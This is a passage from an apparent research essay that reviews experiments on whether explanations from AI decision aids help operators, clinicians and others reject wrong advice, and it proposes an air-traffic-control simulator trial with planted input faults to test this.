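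The Berlin aid named a fault without giving reasons, so those experiments can't show whether an explanation would have helped. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this for operators. In the study, 193 people, mostly students, chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended a vehicle each time, and it was right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

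In both groups, some participants saw only the software's score for each vehicle. The others also saw which conditions, such as a thunderstorm on the route, the software had included and how much each had changed the score. When the software was unreliable, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The map showed the true conditions, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the map with the display. They also had to say whether the software's information was accurate, which helped separate informed choices from lucky ones.

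The fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate. People rejected good advice more often when the software was less reliable, and accepted bad advice more often when it was more reliable. The fuller display eliminated the first effect but did not reduce the second. People who expect good advice may stop comparing it with the map, so making the comparison easier wouldn't help them. This is a serious problem for safety-critical software, which should be wrong far less often than one time in ten.

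Medical experiments show a similar weakness. In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normally trained model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it.

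The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia more readily in older patients. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heat maps could have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but clinicians had to recognise that those parts were irrelevant and then discount the diagnosis.

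Five experiments on personnel selection, published in 2024, had the same result with different users. A total of 1,403 students and personnel staff received correct and incorrect AI advice, and adding heat maps or charts did not offset the harm from the incorrect advice.

An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested 160 people with AI support that sometimes paired correct advice with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning and made the human-AI team perform worse, and the harm persisted after the collaboration ended. For example, a trainee controller who learns from an advisory that airline codes determine turns could later make the same mistake without the software.

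More recent results are mixed. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent of low, medium or high accuracy, in one session with explanations and one without. Performance, trust and confidence were higher with explanations, but the agent's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. The combined performance score also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong diagnoses.

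A 2026 analysis suggests why results differ. Explanations were directly associated with people accepting fewer false recommendations, but they also increased trust in the AI's competence and made people see it as more responsible for the outcome. Both changes were associated with accepting more false recommendations. An explanation could therefore help an operator notice an error but also make the operator less inclined to look for one.

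Meta-analyses support caution about explanations. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference to these results. A smaller meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 also found no gain from explanations over AI predictions alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites baggage screening and face matching as examples of tasks where people with AI assistance were less accurate than the AI.

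These averages cover very different tasks, few of them in control rooms. They also compare people with an AI that gets the same data in the experiment as it did when its accuracy was tested. An operator may be most valuable when the AI's data is different, for example because a fault has frozen its input.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations have worked better when people could use them to check an answer quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five experiments with 731 participants. In the basic task, an AI predicted which exit of a maze was reachable, and in some conditions its explanation showed a path. A wrong path had to cross a wall. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves, so the explanation made little difference. In a hard maze, following the marked path took much less effort than solving the maze, and people accepted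 fewer wrong answers when they had the explanation.

According to the researchers, this happens because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort seems greater. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to change that choice, but not if it takes as much effort to check as the original problem.

The Berlin results fit this account. Students in the 2012 experiment looked at 97.6% of the necessary information when they could check a diagnosis with two readings. The share fell to 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. The group whose aid was most automated was the most likely to skip these interventions.

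Experts benefit too when they can see the evidence directly. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave heat maps to factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and to radiologists looking for lung lesions. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, compared with AI that gave no explanation. A worker can check the highlighted spot for a scratch. In the *JAMA* study, by contrast, a highlighted area of the lung didn't show which of three diseases the patient had.

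Explaining where software is weak may be another way to direct operators' attention. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit in a setting closer to operators' work than most of these experiments. A controller might be told that the software is "less reliable for aircraft below 150 knots", which is relevant to the 70-knot drone but not to a frozen track.

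A message such as "assumes A is 40 miles from the crossing" would be easy to check if another radar displayed A's distance beside it, since the controller would only have to compare two numbers. The message "Turn right because it keeps the aircraft apart" is harder to check because the controller has to project both tracks again.

### Why the results disagree

Some explanations in the maze and factory experiments helped people make better decisions, so explanations do not fail in principle. They may still fail for operators who have come to expect correct advice, because these operators may take any explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. The *JAMA* study and the personnel experiments are consistent with people treating explanations this way.

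Researchers may also have tested the wrong explanations. ARTIMATION's heat map showed which other paths the algorithm had explored, and MAHALO's written explanation gave the target spacing. Neither would have revealed that an aircraft's position was false. This is a good objection to those trials, but it doesn't fully explain the results of Gegoff and colleagues, whose fuller display listed exactly the items the software could get wrong.

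Participants may also have had no independent information to check the advice against. This is a strong explanation for failures caused by false input, such as the frozen track. But the Berlin students had independent readings, and 11 of the 18 who went wrong in 2012 had opened all of them. Operators therefore need independent information to catch false input, but it is not enough. Most plausibly, they also need an explanation that directs them to the right comparison, and a reason to keep making it.

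### A trial with planted input faults

A simulator trial could distinguish these possibilities by varying the explanation and the independent information separately. The trial could use the false track from the running example, which makes the advised right turn dangerous, but give it a current time stamp. The track would place A at 40 miles from the crossing point instead of 34.

One group of controllers would see only the advice. Another would also see a conventional reason, "passes behind B, gap 6.2 miles". A third would see the advice with its main input instead of the reason, "assumes A is 40 miles from the crossing". For half of the faults, controllers would also have a second radar showing A's true position. The table shows whether each explanation should increase correct rejections when that radar is available.

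| If this reading is right | Conventional reason | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations fail in principle | No | No |
| Earlier trials used the wrong explanations | No | Yes |
| Earlier participants had nothing to check against | Yes | Yes |

Without the second radar, neither explanation should help. If one did, the simulator would probably be giving the fault away in some other manner.

The trial should also include a track with an old time stamp. Displaying "position 45 seconds old" should help controllers notice the fault even without a second radar. Another useful test would be an advisory that fails to account for a third aircraft visible on the screen. A list of the traffic considered should be especially helpful in that case, so if it didn't help, that would be strong evidence against relying on explanations during live control.

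Trials need many more participants than they have had so far. Suppose controllers reject half of the bad turns without an explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to three quarters with one. They would need about 58 independent decisions in each group. If every controller faces three such faults with the second radar available, and each controller's decisions are moderately similar to one another (a correlation of 0.2), that takes about 27 controllers per group, or 81 across three groups, compared with the 32 that MAHALO analysed.

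The faults must also be rare, because one failure can change how people check for the rest of the session. Six faults among 300 advisories, spread over several days, would be a workable compromise. The researchers should report each controller's first fault separately, since it is the most like a real, unexpected one. They would also need a group that handles the same conflicts without advice, to separate dangerous turns caused by the software from those caused by difficult traffic.

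After each fault, the simulator should stop and ask the controller where each radar showed A. The answers and eye-tracking would together distinguish controllers who never looked, those who looked but missed the difference, and those who noticed it but still accepted the turn. The main results would be the shares of good and bad advisories accepted within the 47 seconds available, and the distance at which the aircraft passed. Even at one in 50 advisories, faults would be far more frequent than a controller should meet at work, so the trial would probably overestimate how often controllers catch them.
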